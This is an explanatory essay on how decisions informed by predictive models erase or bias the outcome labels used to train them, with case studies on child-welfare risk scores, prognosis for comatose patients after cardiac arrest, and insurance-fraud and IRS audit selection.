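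All of this applies to one simple model that didn't have the text of the allegation, because the county didn't upload the text of calls to the state's servers. A model with that text would overcome much of this disadvantage. Grimon and Mills also calculated what would happen if the county could somehow investigate the 30 per cent of children who later came to the most harm. If visits are very effective, this would work better than having workers decide with the score, so a better algorithm could improve on their decisions.

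### More action at high risk in Northampton County

In a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, workers did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

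| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | teams deciding whether to investigate | supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | no increase in investigations | more placements and services |
| Main sign of benefit | fewer hospital visits linked to harm | fewer later reports |

The trials conflict less than they first appear to. Colorado's main decision was whether to investigate, while the Northampton results concern what the county did for a family afterwards. Only 2 per cent of the Colorado children entered foster care during the trial, and Grimon and Mills had about a one-in-five chance of detecting even a 15 per cent change, so they could have missed a modest rise in removals. The trials do seem to differ on services, since Colorado workers opened slightly fewer prevention cases for high scorers when they had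 the tool.

The most likely explanation is that different people saw the score, for different reasons. The Colorado teams had just heard the allegation, and their training stressed that the score covered only a family's history. In Northampton, the score was meant to direct supervisors' attention. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron said the researchers were "nudging" supervisors and workers to look closely at high-risk families, but not telling them to remove a child.

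Northampton officials described an even more direct use of the score to a county council committee, according to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*. Front-line screeners didn't see the score, but supervisors ran it on every report that a screener wanted to drop. If it was between 1 and 8, the supervisor didn't have to read the file. For those files, the screener decided first, then the AI, and nobody reviewed the result. If the trial kept a similar arrangement, supervisors would have spent their time mainly on children with high scores, which would naturally have led to more action for them.

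It is also harder to tell whether the Northampton children were safer. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people were reporting, so even unnecessary placements can reduce reports. Services might reduce reports by helping the family, or increase them by bringing more professionals into the home. Hospital records would help, especially since re-referrals and hospital visits led to different conclusions in Colorado.

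A score that leads to more removals also distorts the data used to train and test later versions of the tool. Suppose 30 of 100 high-scoring children would have entered foster care without the tool, and 36 do with it. If a developer later tests the tool against removals, it will seem to predict them better than before, partly because supervisors acted on its predictions.

Elsewhere, workers have mostly responded weakly to risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 reports, some of which had a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history or missed the context. Only two decisions changed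 because of a high score.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families but had no effect at higher risk, and its effect shrank over time. This modest result is more credible because Vaithianathan led the development of several of these tools, including the one in the Colorado trial.

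### Learning from workers where they agree

If removal is a poor label, a developer could use the workers' own decisions instead, but those depend on who takes the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in cases with the same risk score. A developer could ask several workers to judge each case and keep the answers they agree on, but that is expensive, and an agency's archive usually holds only one decision per case.

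*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate where workers would have agreed. The method first trains a model on past decisions to predict whether a worker would screen in a given case. It then uses influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one past decision counted slightly more in training. Adding up these influences for each worker shows whether a prediction depends on many workers' decisions or only a few.

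For example, suppose 20 workers have handled a county's calls, and the model makes these predictions:

| Kind of call | Predicted chance of screening in | Whose decisions drive the prediction | Label for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler left alone, parent with a history of drug abuse | 97% | 14 workers | screen in |
| Untidy home, reported at night | 96% | mostly one night-shift worker | removal record |
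| Missed school | 55% | 16 workers | removal record |

Only the first prediction is both confident and widely supported, so the method treats it as the workers' shared judgment. The second could reflect one person's habit, and the third shows that workers disagree. The final model trains on the workers' judgment for the first kind of call and on recorded removals for the others.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors also describe two ways to use the same information after training. One is to train separate models of workers' decisions and of removals, and use the model of workers' decisions where workers seem to agree. The other, deferral, passes those cases to a worker.

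The method can help a hotline identify children who need help but not foster care. A model trained only on removals does not learn to flag them. The method also provides labels where overlap fails, such as for a kind of call that workers always screen out.

In child-hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers treated as high-risk but that models trained on removals did not. Their method significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning that a larger share of the cases it flagged belonged in the high-risk group. The result shows that the hotline records contain judgments that workers share but the removal label leaves out.

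Experts can agree and still be wrong, though, and nobody can tell from the archive when this happens. Workers in one county have often had the same training and heard about the same tragedies, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The method also relies on agreement most where outcomes are missing, so nobody can check whether the experts were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the inferred labels flag each demographic group before using the labels. A large gap is a reason for caution, but it could reflect either bias or a real difference in risk.

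In the Colorado trial, teams working without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at similar risk. The estimate is rough, since the trial included only 170 Black children. But if many workers shared that tendency, the method could wrongly record it as expert knowledge.

### Poor families and the records they leave

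Critics' broader objection is that the records themselves reflect how closely the state watches poor families. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool published by the American Civil Liberties Union, uses the term "family regulation system", reflecting an argument that agencies often punish families for poverty when they could support them. StateScoop cites a United Nations report that attributes more than 75 per cent of American foster-care removals to neglect allegations, many of which stem from unstable housing, a lack of food or poor access to medical care. The Allegheny tool covers such cases, which range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) similarly argues that New York City's model draws on racially stratified data.

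The inputs and the label can share this bias. The county can use records of a parent's addiction treatment if it was through a public programme, but probably not if the parent paid a private clinic. If agencies are also quicker to remove children from poor homes, testing the algorithm against removals will make that bias look like accuracy.

Supporters of the Allegheny tool reply by citing outcomes recorded outside the agency. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) cites a comparison with hospital records in which the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores had almost three times the injury rate of the lower-scoring half. Their rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide was ten times that of the lowest-risk children. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because poverty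 may raise the risk of injury and doctors may be quicker to suspect abuse in poor families. The comparison also doesn't show whether an investigation helps high-scoring children.

Another reply is that the tool should be compared with workers who have no tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that before the Allegheny tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 31 per cent and nearly halved the gap in removals after an investigation. Two of the three researchers built the tool, which they disclose, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes in the county.

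Critics who want less surveillance may not find this reassuring. In the 2020 study of the faulty scores, investigations of the highest-scoring cases rose for both Black and white children after the launch, and rose slightly more for white children. A county can narrow a racial gap by investigating more white families without investigating fewer Black families.

In Colorado, the score seemed to reduce gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these reductions aren't statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how their software compared the groups.

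The estimate of whom the algorithm alone would investigate is firmer, because it depends only on the scores and a fixed number of visits, not on the missing outcomes. Under full delegation, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. This evidence supports critics of automation, at least for this tool, but it also supports letting workers see the score.

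Families also have no way to challenge a score. The Associated Press reported that Allegheny families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know it. The county keeps the score from investigators too, which limits its influence on removals. But the score has already influenced the decision to investigate, and a family that did nothing wrong can't find out whether a mistake in its records led to the investigation.

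## Coma after cardiac arrest: outcomes that treatment decisions erase

In Colorado, researchers used hospital records to partly check screening decisions that the agency couldn't verify itself. No outside record can provide such a check for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, because the decision a model would inform often ends the patient's life.

Cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen supply, and many people who are resuscitated stay unconscious for days on life support. Doctors then try to judge whether the patient can ever wake up. If they see no chance, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes one such patient, Hans, who is 62 and whose tests point to severe brain damage. Withdrawing treatment may be a reasonable decision for him and his family, but if the prognosis is wrong, nobody will ever find out,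 because his death would show only that life support was keeping him alive. In sepsis, by contrast, the records at least include how patients fared on the treatment they received.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. When life support was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest and a quarter within 37 hours. Among the patients who recovered, half took longer than 47 hours to wake and a quarter longer than 91 hours. Some families therefore decided at a time when a patient who could recover might still have been unconscious.

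Of the 2,391 patients, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 left unresponsive or progressed to brain death. The other 1,431 have no usable label. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them, and the remaining 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors held back some treatments. The recovery rate with continued treatment would be 26 per cent if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86 per cent if all of them could. Elmer and colleagues consider these bounds too wide to be useful.

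### How a prognosis can confirm itself

Medical researchers often avoid the bounds by assuming that every withdrawal of life support was right and recording each resulting death as "would not have recovered". A model trained on such records can start a self-fulfilling loop. Suppose 20 per cent of patients with a certain worrying sign would wake if treatment continued, and doctors can't tell which ones. They withdraw life support from 80 of the first 100. A model trained on the results predicts low chances of recovery, and doctors who see its predictions withdraw life support from 95 of the next 100.

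| | First 100 patients | Next 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Life support withdrawn | 80 | 95 |
| Treatment continued | 20 | 5 |
| Woke up | 4 | 1 |
| Recovery rate in the records | 4% | 1% |
| Died but would have woken | 16 | 19 |

The patients' real prospects did not change, but the recorded recovery rate fell from 4 to 1 per cent. A new model trained on the second group would predict even lower chances of recovery, and its predictions would appear accurate when tested against those records.

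van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to end-stage cancer patients with a poor predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose that with radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and that only 20 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive without it. If the two groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the hospital adopts it, because more of the patients with poor predictions now die.

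The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. This setting is enough to show that a good AUROC after launch isn't evidence of safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the loop but create a different bias. At a weight of zero, the model learns only from patients with known outcomes. In Elmer and colleagues' cohort, 65 per cent of those patients recovered, partly because doctors had kept treating the patients who looked most likely to recover.

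Randomised trials can have a similar problem. If a drug makes patients drowsier, doctors may withdraw life support from more of them, and the drug will appear to kill people. According to a *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, most cardiac arrest trials don't systematically report withdrawal practices.

### Ten ways to fill in the same blanks

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) introduced the term label indeterminacy for this situation in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*. They define it as occurring when some true labels are unknowable and every method of estimating them involves arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions, so there is no principled way to choose between the methods.

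To find out how much the choice matters, they trained ten models on the records of 2,676 patients, of whom 1,026 had known outcomes. The models were all of the same type and differed only in how they handled the other 1,650 patients. For most of those, Schoeffer and colleagues had three expert estimates of the chance of recovery. Six of the ten methods show the range:

| Handling of patients with unknown outcomes | Main assumption | AUROC on known outcomes | Share of unknown patients given a chance of 1% or less |
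|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | outcomes are missing at random | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Count them all as "no recovery" | every withdrawal was right | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | a truly similar patient exists | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Average the experts' estimates | all experts deserve equal weight | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic expert | the optimist is right | 0.926 | 0.6% |
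| Add only patients whom all experts gave 1% or less | experts who agree are right | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The last method, like the one for child-protection hotlines, relies on agreement between experts. All ten models had an AUROC between 0.921 and 0.927, so AUROC doesn't help in choosing between them. But doctors often consider withdrawing life support when the chance of recovery is below 1 per cent, and the share of patients below that threshold ranges from 0.6 to 52 per cent depending on the model.

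For 323 patients, about a fifth of those with unknown outcomes, one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1 per cent or less and another put it above 10 per cent. Recalibrating the models wouldn't fix this, because they also rank patients differently. 74 patients were in the bottom third for likely recovery under at least one of the ten models and in the top third under another. The models disagreed less about patients with known outcomes, so ordinary variation between models doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

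The ten methods aren't equally defensible, though. Assuming that every withdrawal was right makes little sense when the tool is meant to improve those decisions. Rounding probably also explains some of the spread. Schoeffer and colleagues converted each expert's answer to the top of its range, so "up to 1 per cent" became exactly 1 per cent, and a single more optimistic expert could lift the average above the threshold. Still, two reasonable ways of using the same experts gave very different results. Averaging their estimates put 6.9 per cent of patients at or below the threshold, while adding only the patients they agreed had almost no chance put 43.9 per cent there.

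### What 38 experts believed

To get the estimates, Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists from several countries, who spent more than 1,000 hours in total reviewing cases. Groups of three or four met by video, went through a patient's history, brain scans and EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and asked questions. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

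| Threshold | All experts below it | Experts split | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 patients (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's main finding is that 63.8 per cent of these patients "were believed to have had a chance of recovery". That figure includes every patient whom at least one expert gave a chance of 1 per cent or more, so asking more experts about each patient would tend to raise it. The median estimate was below 1 per cent. The disagreement between experts is more worrying. For almost half of the patients, whether the estimate reached 1 per cent depended on which expert answered. Even so, the experts' median confidence was "very certain".

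Elmer and colleagues ran two checks on the experts. When the same experts saw 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically didn't change. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert rated any of these patients' chances of recovery below the 25 to 50 per cent range. This second test was probably fairly easy, since the experts saw information up to discharge. It also can't show whether patients rated at 1 per cent have a 1 per cent chance of recovery or, say, a 10 per cent chance.

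Checking that would require continued treatment for many such patients. Even if 100 of them stayed on life support and none woke, the true chance of waking could still be about 3 per cent.

The experts also knew that the patients they were rating had died, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. More fundamentally, all the experts had learned to make prognoses in a field where withdrawing life support hides wrong ones. A specialist who has watched hundreds of patients die after withdrawal has learned from much the same evidence as a model that counts every such death as "no recovery".

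Expert estimates can therefore represent what well-informed specialists believe and where they disagree, but not what would have happened. Averaging the estimates can produce a number that none of the experts believes. If two experts put the chance at zero and a third puts it at 25 per cent, the average is about 8 per cent.

### Training on outcomes and opinions together

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates in training without treating them as outcomes. Its data cover 2,497 patients from the same research programme. The paper calls 1,068 of them "certain", of whom 726 recovered and 342 didn't. The other 1,429 are "uncertain", and each has three to five expert estimates.

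Shen and colleagues turn each expert's answer into a probability and average the probabilities for each patient to get an expert pseudo-label. If three experts answer "no chance", "up to 1 per cent" and "5 to 10 per cent", the pseudo-label is (0 + 0.01 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.037.

They then train a small neural network to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets:

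loss = L_certain + λ × L_align

L_certain = Σ wᵢ × BCE(fᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

L_align = average of (fⱼ − pⱼ)²

The first part, L_certain, covers only patients with known outcomes. f is the model's predicted chance of recovery, and y is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who recovered, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The weight w is 1 for patients who recovered and ω for patients who didn't, so a higher ω lowers the model's predicted chances of recovery.

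The second part, L_align, covers only the uncertain patients and penalises the squared gap between the prediction and the pseudo-label p. The setting λ controls how much the experts' opinions count, and at zero they have no effect on the model.

For example, suppose ω = 8, λ = 0.5, and there are only three patients. The first recovered and had a prediction of 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.22. The second didn't recover and had a prediction of 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.36 that counts eight times. The weighted average of these two losses is (0.22 + 8 × 0.36)/9, or about 0.34. The third patient's outcome is uncertain and has a pseudo-label of 0.037. A prediction of 0.4 for this patient adds 0.5 × 0.363², or about 0.07, for a total loss of 0.41.

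Shen and colleagues evaluated the two groups separately, as Schoeffer and colleagues had recommended. They scored predictions against real outcomes for patients whose outcomes were certain, and measured the average distance between predictions and the experts' estimates for the uncertain patients. They tested 42 combinations of ω and λ, as well as simpler methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

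| Model | AUROC (certain) | Brier score (certain) | Mean distance from experts (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, with average expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural, known outcomes only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural, moderate alignment (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural, strong alignment (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

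The neural model trained only on known outcomes and the strongly aligned one have practically the same AUROC, 0.882 and 0.884, but they differ greatly on the other two measures. AUROC hardly changes when nearly all the predictions are lowered together.

The model trained only on known outcomes is much more accurate for the certain patients, with a Brier score of 0.116. But it learned from a group in which 68 per cent recovered, and its predictions for uncertain patients differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. Many of these patients get predictions similar to those for people who recovered, which could give families false hope.

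The strongly aligned model differs from the experts by only about 5 points, but its Brier score for patients with known outcomes is 0.407, worse than the score of about 0.22 from giving every one of those patients a 68 per cent chance of recovery. Setting ω to 32 trains the model as if only about 6 per cent of the certain group had recovered. The model stays close to the experts partly by giving almost everyone a low probability, including patients whom every expert had put above 1 per cent. The moderately aligned model scores 0.230, which is also slightly worse than giving everyone 68 per cent.

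Neither model is clearly better, because one measure compares predictions with known outcomes and the other compares them with experts' opinions. If the experts were much too pessimistic, part of the 41-point gap would be their error, and moving the model's predictions closer to theirs would make it worse. If they were about right, the model trained only on known outcomes would be dangerously optimistic about the patients for whom families most need a prognosis. No weighting of the two measures can settle which model is better without the missing outcomes.

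The conflict arises because the model must give the same estimate to patients with the same recorded features, which include age, heart rhythm and early response to pain. Of two such patients, one may have recovered while experts gave the other almost no chance. The experts may have seen something in the second patient's scans or EEG, neither of which the model had, or they may have been too pessimistic. If they did see something, adding scans and EEG to the model could reduce the conflict.

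### Patients whose treatment continued

Some evidence suggests that the experts' pessimism is often justified. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had recovered with at most moderate disability.

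Doctors checked these patients for four bad signs: absent eye reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG, no brain response to nerve stimulation, and a high level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. None of the 16 patients with two or more of these signs within 14 days recovered well. With so few patients, the true rate of good recovery could still be as high as about 20 per cent. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger Korean and Italian studies, from places where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, that also found no good recoveries among patients with pairs of signs.

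They also examined 39 patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal of treatment. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly on continued treatment, so the self-fulfilling loop is probably not the main reason that bad signs go with bad outcomes.

This supports basing decisions to withdraw treatment on several clear signs, but fewer than a quarter of the German patients with poor outcomes had two of them. Timing also matters. One patient had two bad signs in the first week and none in the second, and later recovered. Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, recommend waiting at least 72 hours and combining several kinds of test, and note that some patients wake 12 to 25 days after the arrest.

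### What a model can do at the bedside

Full delegation is very hard to justify here, because nobody can measure a model's error rate among the patients whose treatment it would stop. Having a doctor approve each recommendation doesn't solve this, since the doctor can't check the prediction either and may have learned from the same biased outcomes.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a model should instead predict something people can observe, such as how experts judged similar patients or whether they disagreed. If the model predicts disagreement, a doctor could get a second opinion or wait a few more days. The hospital could also run several models with different labelling assumptions and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. Both approaches could show doctors when a confident-looking prediction is uncertain, though neither reveals the patient's true chance of waking.

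A model that prompts doctors only to continue treatment would also produce better data than one that prompts withdrawal, because doctors would see whether those patients wake. But longer treatment can be a burden on the patient, and of the 58 people in the German study who were alive after a year, 25 were severely disabled. Elmer and colleagues point out that a family can reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, because the patient might not have wanted the life that would follow.

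## Insurance claims and tax returns: outcomes known only after inspection

A hospital can't learn whether a patient would have woken if doctors had continued life support. An insurer can usually learn whether a claim is fraudulent, but only by paying someone to investigate it. Tax and customs offices are in the same position. None of them can afford to check everything, so many use a model to choose which cases to inspect.

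The results of those inspections then become training data for the next version of the model. A model that selects cases for inspection therefore also determines which cases get labels, and the kinds of case it never selects get none.

### How bad luck can hide fraud

Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of claims for stolen luggage and broken windscreens. Fraud accounts for 20 per cent of the luggage claims and 10 per cent of the windscreen claims, but the insurer doesn't know either rate, so it starts by investigating 20 claims of each type. On average it would find four frauds among the luggage claims, but it finds only one. The chance of finding one or none is about 7 per cent. Among the windscreen claims it finds two, as expected.

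The insurer now estimates the fraud rate at 5 per cent for luggage claims and 10 per cent for windscreen claims. If it always investigates the type with the higher estimate, it will now check only windscreen claims. Those investigations keep confirming the 10 per cent estimate, which is correct. The 5 per cent estimate for luggage is wrong, but the insurer gets no new luggage results to correct it. A long run of honest windscreen claims could push the windscreen estimate below 5 per cent and send the insurer back to luggage, but the chance of that ever happening is only about one in six.

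The insurer could instead divide its investigations in proportion to the two estimates, so that a third of them go to luggage. If the next 300 investigations cover 100 luggage claims and 200 windscreen claims, it should find about 20 frauds in each group. Its estimate for luggage then rises to 21 out of 120, or 17.5 per cent, and luggage gets almost two-thirds of the investigations.

| Strategy in the long run | Luggage claims investigated | Windscreen claims investigated | Frauds found per 1,000 investigations |
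|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on windscreens | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| In proportion to estimated fraud | 667 | 333 | 167 |
| Luggage only, with the true rates known | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

Randomising has a lasting cost, since the insurer keeps checking windscreen claims even after its estimates are right. But it protects the insurer when an early sample makes a type of claim look safer than it is. Without random checks, nobody would investigate those claims and the mistake would remain. The opposite mistake is less harmful because the insurer investigates more of the claims it wrongly suspects and finds out that most are honest.

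### Always picking the most suspicious claim

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this problem with a model that scores each claim on several characteristics:

P(fraud) = g(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …), where g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Each x is a characteristic of the claim, and each θ is that characteristic's weight. The insurer starts with a rough belief about the weights, investigates a claim, and updates its belief using Bayes' rule. Under the "most-likely" strategy, it always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Under the randomised strategy, it picks a claim at random, with probability proportional to the claim's predicted chance of fraud.

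Revelas and colleagues prove that the insurer doesn't need to correct its updates for either kind of selection as long as its choice of claim depends only on past results, because the selection probabilities then cancel out of Bayes' rule. But even with correct updates, the insurer learns very little from some claims. If x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 in every claim it investigates, it can learn only the sum of the two weights. If all the characteristics are 0, it learns nothing, because the predicted chance of fraud is 50 per cent whatever the weights are.

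The first simulation set both true weights to 1 and the insurer's starting guesses to 2 and 1. The characteristics ranged from 0 to 1, and each strategy ran 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The most-likely strategy always picked a claim with x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the insurer learned that the weights add up to 2 but not what each one is. Its estimates settled on wrong values. They should end up near 1.5 and 0.5, because nothing in the results contradicts the initial belief that the first weight is larger by 1. The insurer would then correctly estimate an 88 per cent chance of fraud for the claims it investigates, but it would estimate 82 per cent for a claim with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, when the true figure is 73 per cent.

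The randomised strategy picked varied claims, and its estimates converged to the true weights. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that a strategy learns the true weights if the average of xxᵀ over the investigated claims approaches a fixed, invertible matrix, where x is the column vector of a claim's characteristics. Roughly, this requires the characteristics to keep varying and not always move together.

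Every claim in this simulation has at least a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent, which is far from realistic. When fraud is rare, drawing claims in proportion to risk can send most investigations to low-risk claims. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims have a 40 per cent chance of fraud and the other 9,900 have a 1 per cent chance. The first group's chances add up to 40 and the second group's to 99, so 71 per cent of investigations would go to the second group. Only about 12 per cent of investigations would find fraud, compared with 40 per cent if the insurer checked only the riskiest claims. The insurer would probably do better to reserve a small, fixed share of its investigations for random checks.

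### Comparison with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is an older way to balance catching fraud with learning about it. The insurer divides claims into groups and keeps a range of plausible fraud rates for each one. At each step it draws one rate at random from each group's range and investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. A group with few past investigations has a wide range, so the insurer sometimes investigates its claims even if its estimated fraud rate is low.

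Revelas and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with their randomised strategy on claims with a single characteristic, where the true chance of fraud fell from 50 per cent to under 1 per cent as the characteristic rose. At each of 1,000 steps, the insurer received 100 claims and investigated one. The randomised strategy learned the chance of fraud across the whole range. Thompson sampling, with the claims divided into 50 groups, quickly learned the high fraud rates but remained poor at estimating the low ones, because it rarely selected claims from those groups for investigation.

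This comparison strongly favours the randomised strategy, which was given the formula for the curve and had to estimate only one number. Thompson sampling had to estimate 50 separate rates from an average of 20 investigations each. The comparison also measured how well each method estimated the fraud rates, not how much fraud it caught. An insurer may not care much whether a low-risk group's fraud rate is 1 or 4 per cent.

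### Two kinds of audit at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally used separate audits for learning and for catching underpayment. Its National Research Program groups tax returns by features such as income and tax credits claimed, then picks returns at random within each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line.

The IRS uses the results for three main purposes. It estimates the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time, which it projected at $688 billion for 2021. It also estimates improper payments, such as tax credits paid in the wrong amount, and trains the Discriminant Function (DIF), a formula that scores returns by how likely an audit is to lead to a significant change. The IRS uses these scores to choose returns for operational audits, which are narrower and meant to collect money.

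*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS doesn't use the operational audits to retrain DIF, so the formula's selections can't distort its training data. The random sample also gives every kind of return some chance of an audit, which satisfies the overlap condition. However, the IRS learns less than it could from its operational audits.

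### One set of audits for both aims

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, tested whether a single set of audits could both bring in money and measure underpayment. They used the research audits for 2006 to 2014, between 12,756 and 15,635 a year. Every return in this pool had been thoroughly audited, so they could test any selection rule without guessing missing outcomes. This is a big advantage over the bail records, where the outcome depended on the judge's decision.

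For each simulated year, an algorithm could choose 600 returns to audit from a pool of more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, and its choices for the first two years were random. The simulation was run 20 times with different subsets of the data. Most methods used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.

Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, can first select a few of the highest-scoring returns. It then sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, draws a bin, favoring those with higher average risk, and picks a return at random from that bin. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the researchers can weight the results to represent all returns, much as a court can weight released defendants to represent those it held.

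| Method | Extra tax found | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of that estimate (standard deviation) | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
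| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Always picking the returns with the highest predictions brought in the most money, though the confidence intervals for all four targeted methods overlap. This strategy evidently didn't get stuck as it did in the insurance simulation. It began with two years of random audits, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that prediction errors and year-to-year changes in the returns also led it to audit many kinds of return. They warn that this accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

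Always picking the highest predictions did much worse at measuring underpayment, with a bias of 16.4 per cent. Adding some random audits reduced the bias to 6.1 per cent. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated it, but its estimates varied so much that they were typically further from the truth than those of the other two methods. When both bias and spread are counted, the typical error was about 31 per cent for the highest-revenue version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, compared with 19 per cent for always picking the highest predictions and 10 per cent when some random audits were added.

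Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method because it is guaranteed to be unbiased, which US agencies often need for official estimates. Random errors also tend to cancel out over several years, whereas a bias persists. But an insurer with no such legal duty might reasonably choose the mixture.

### Fewer random audits and newer models

The IRS has since cut its research sample sharply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the figures in GAO's *Tax Gap*:

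| Tax year | Research audits | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14,200 | random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | only returns needed for yearly estimates of improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | half by the old method, half using AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | random within groups formed using AI |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 as in 2020, plus 2,500 high-risk returns |

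The new process resembles the work of Henderson and colleagues. A model first scores the returns for risk. To choose the 1,500, the IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new kinds of underpayment, then draws at random within each group, so every return has a chance of being selected. It picks the other 2,500 because the model predicts a large change in tax.

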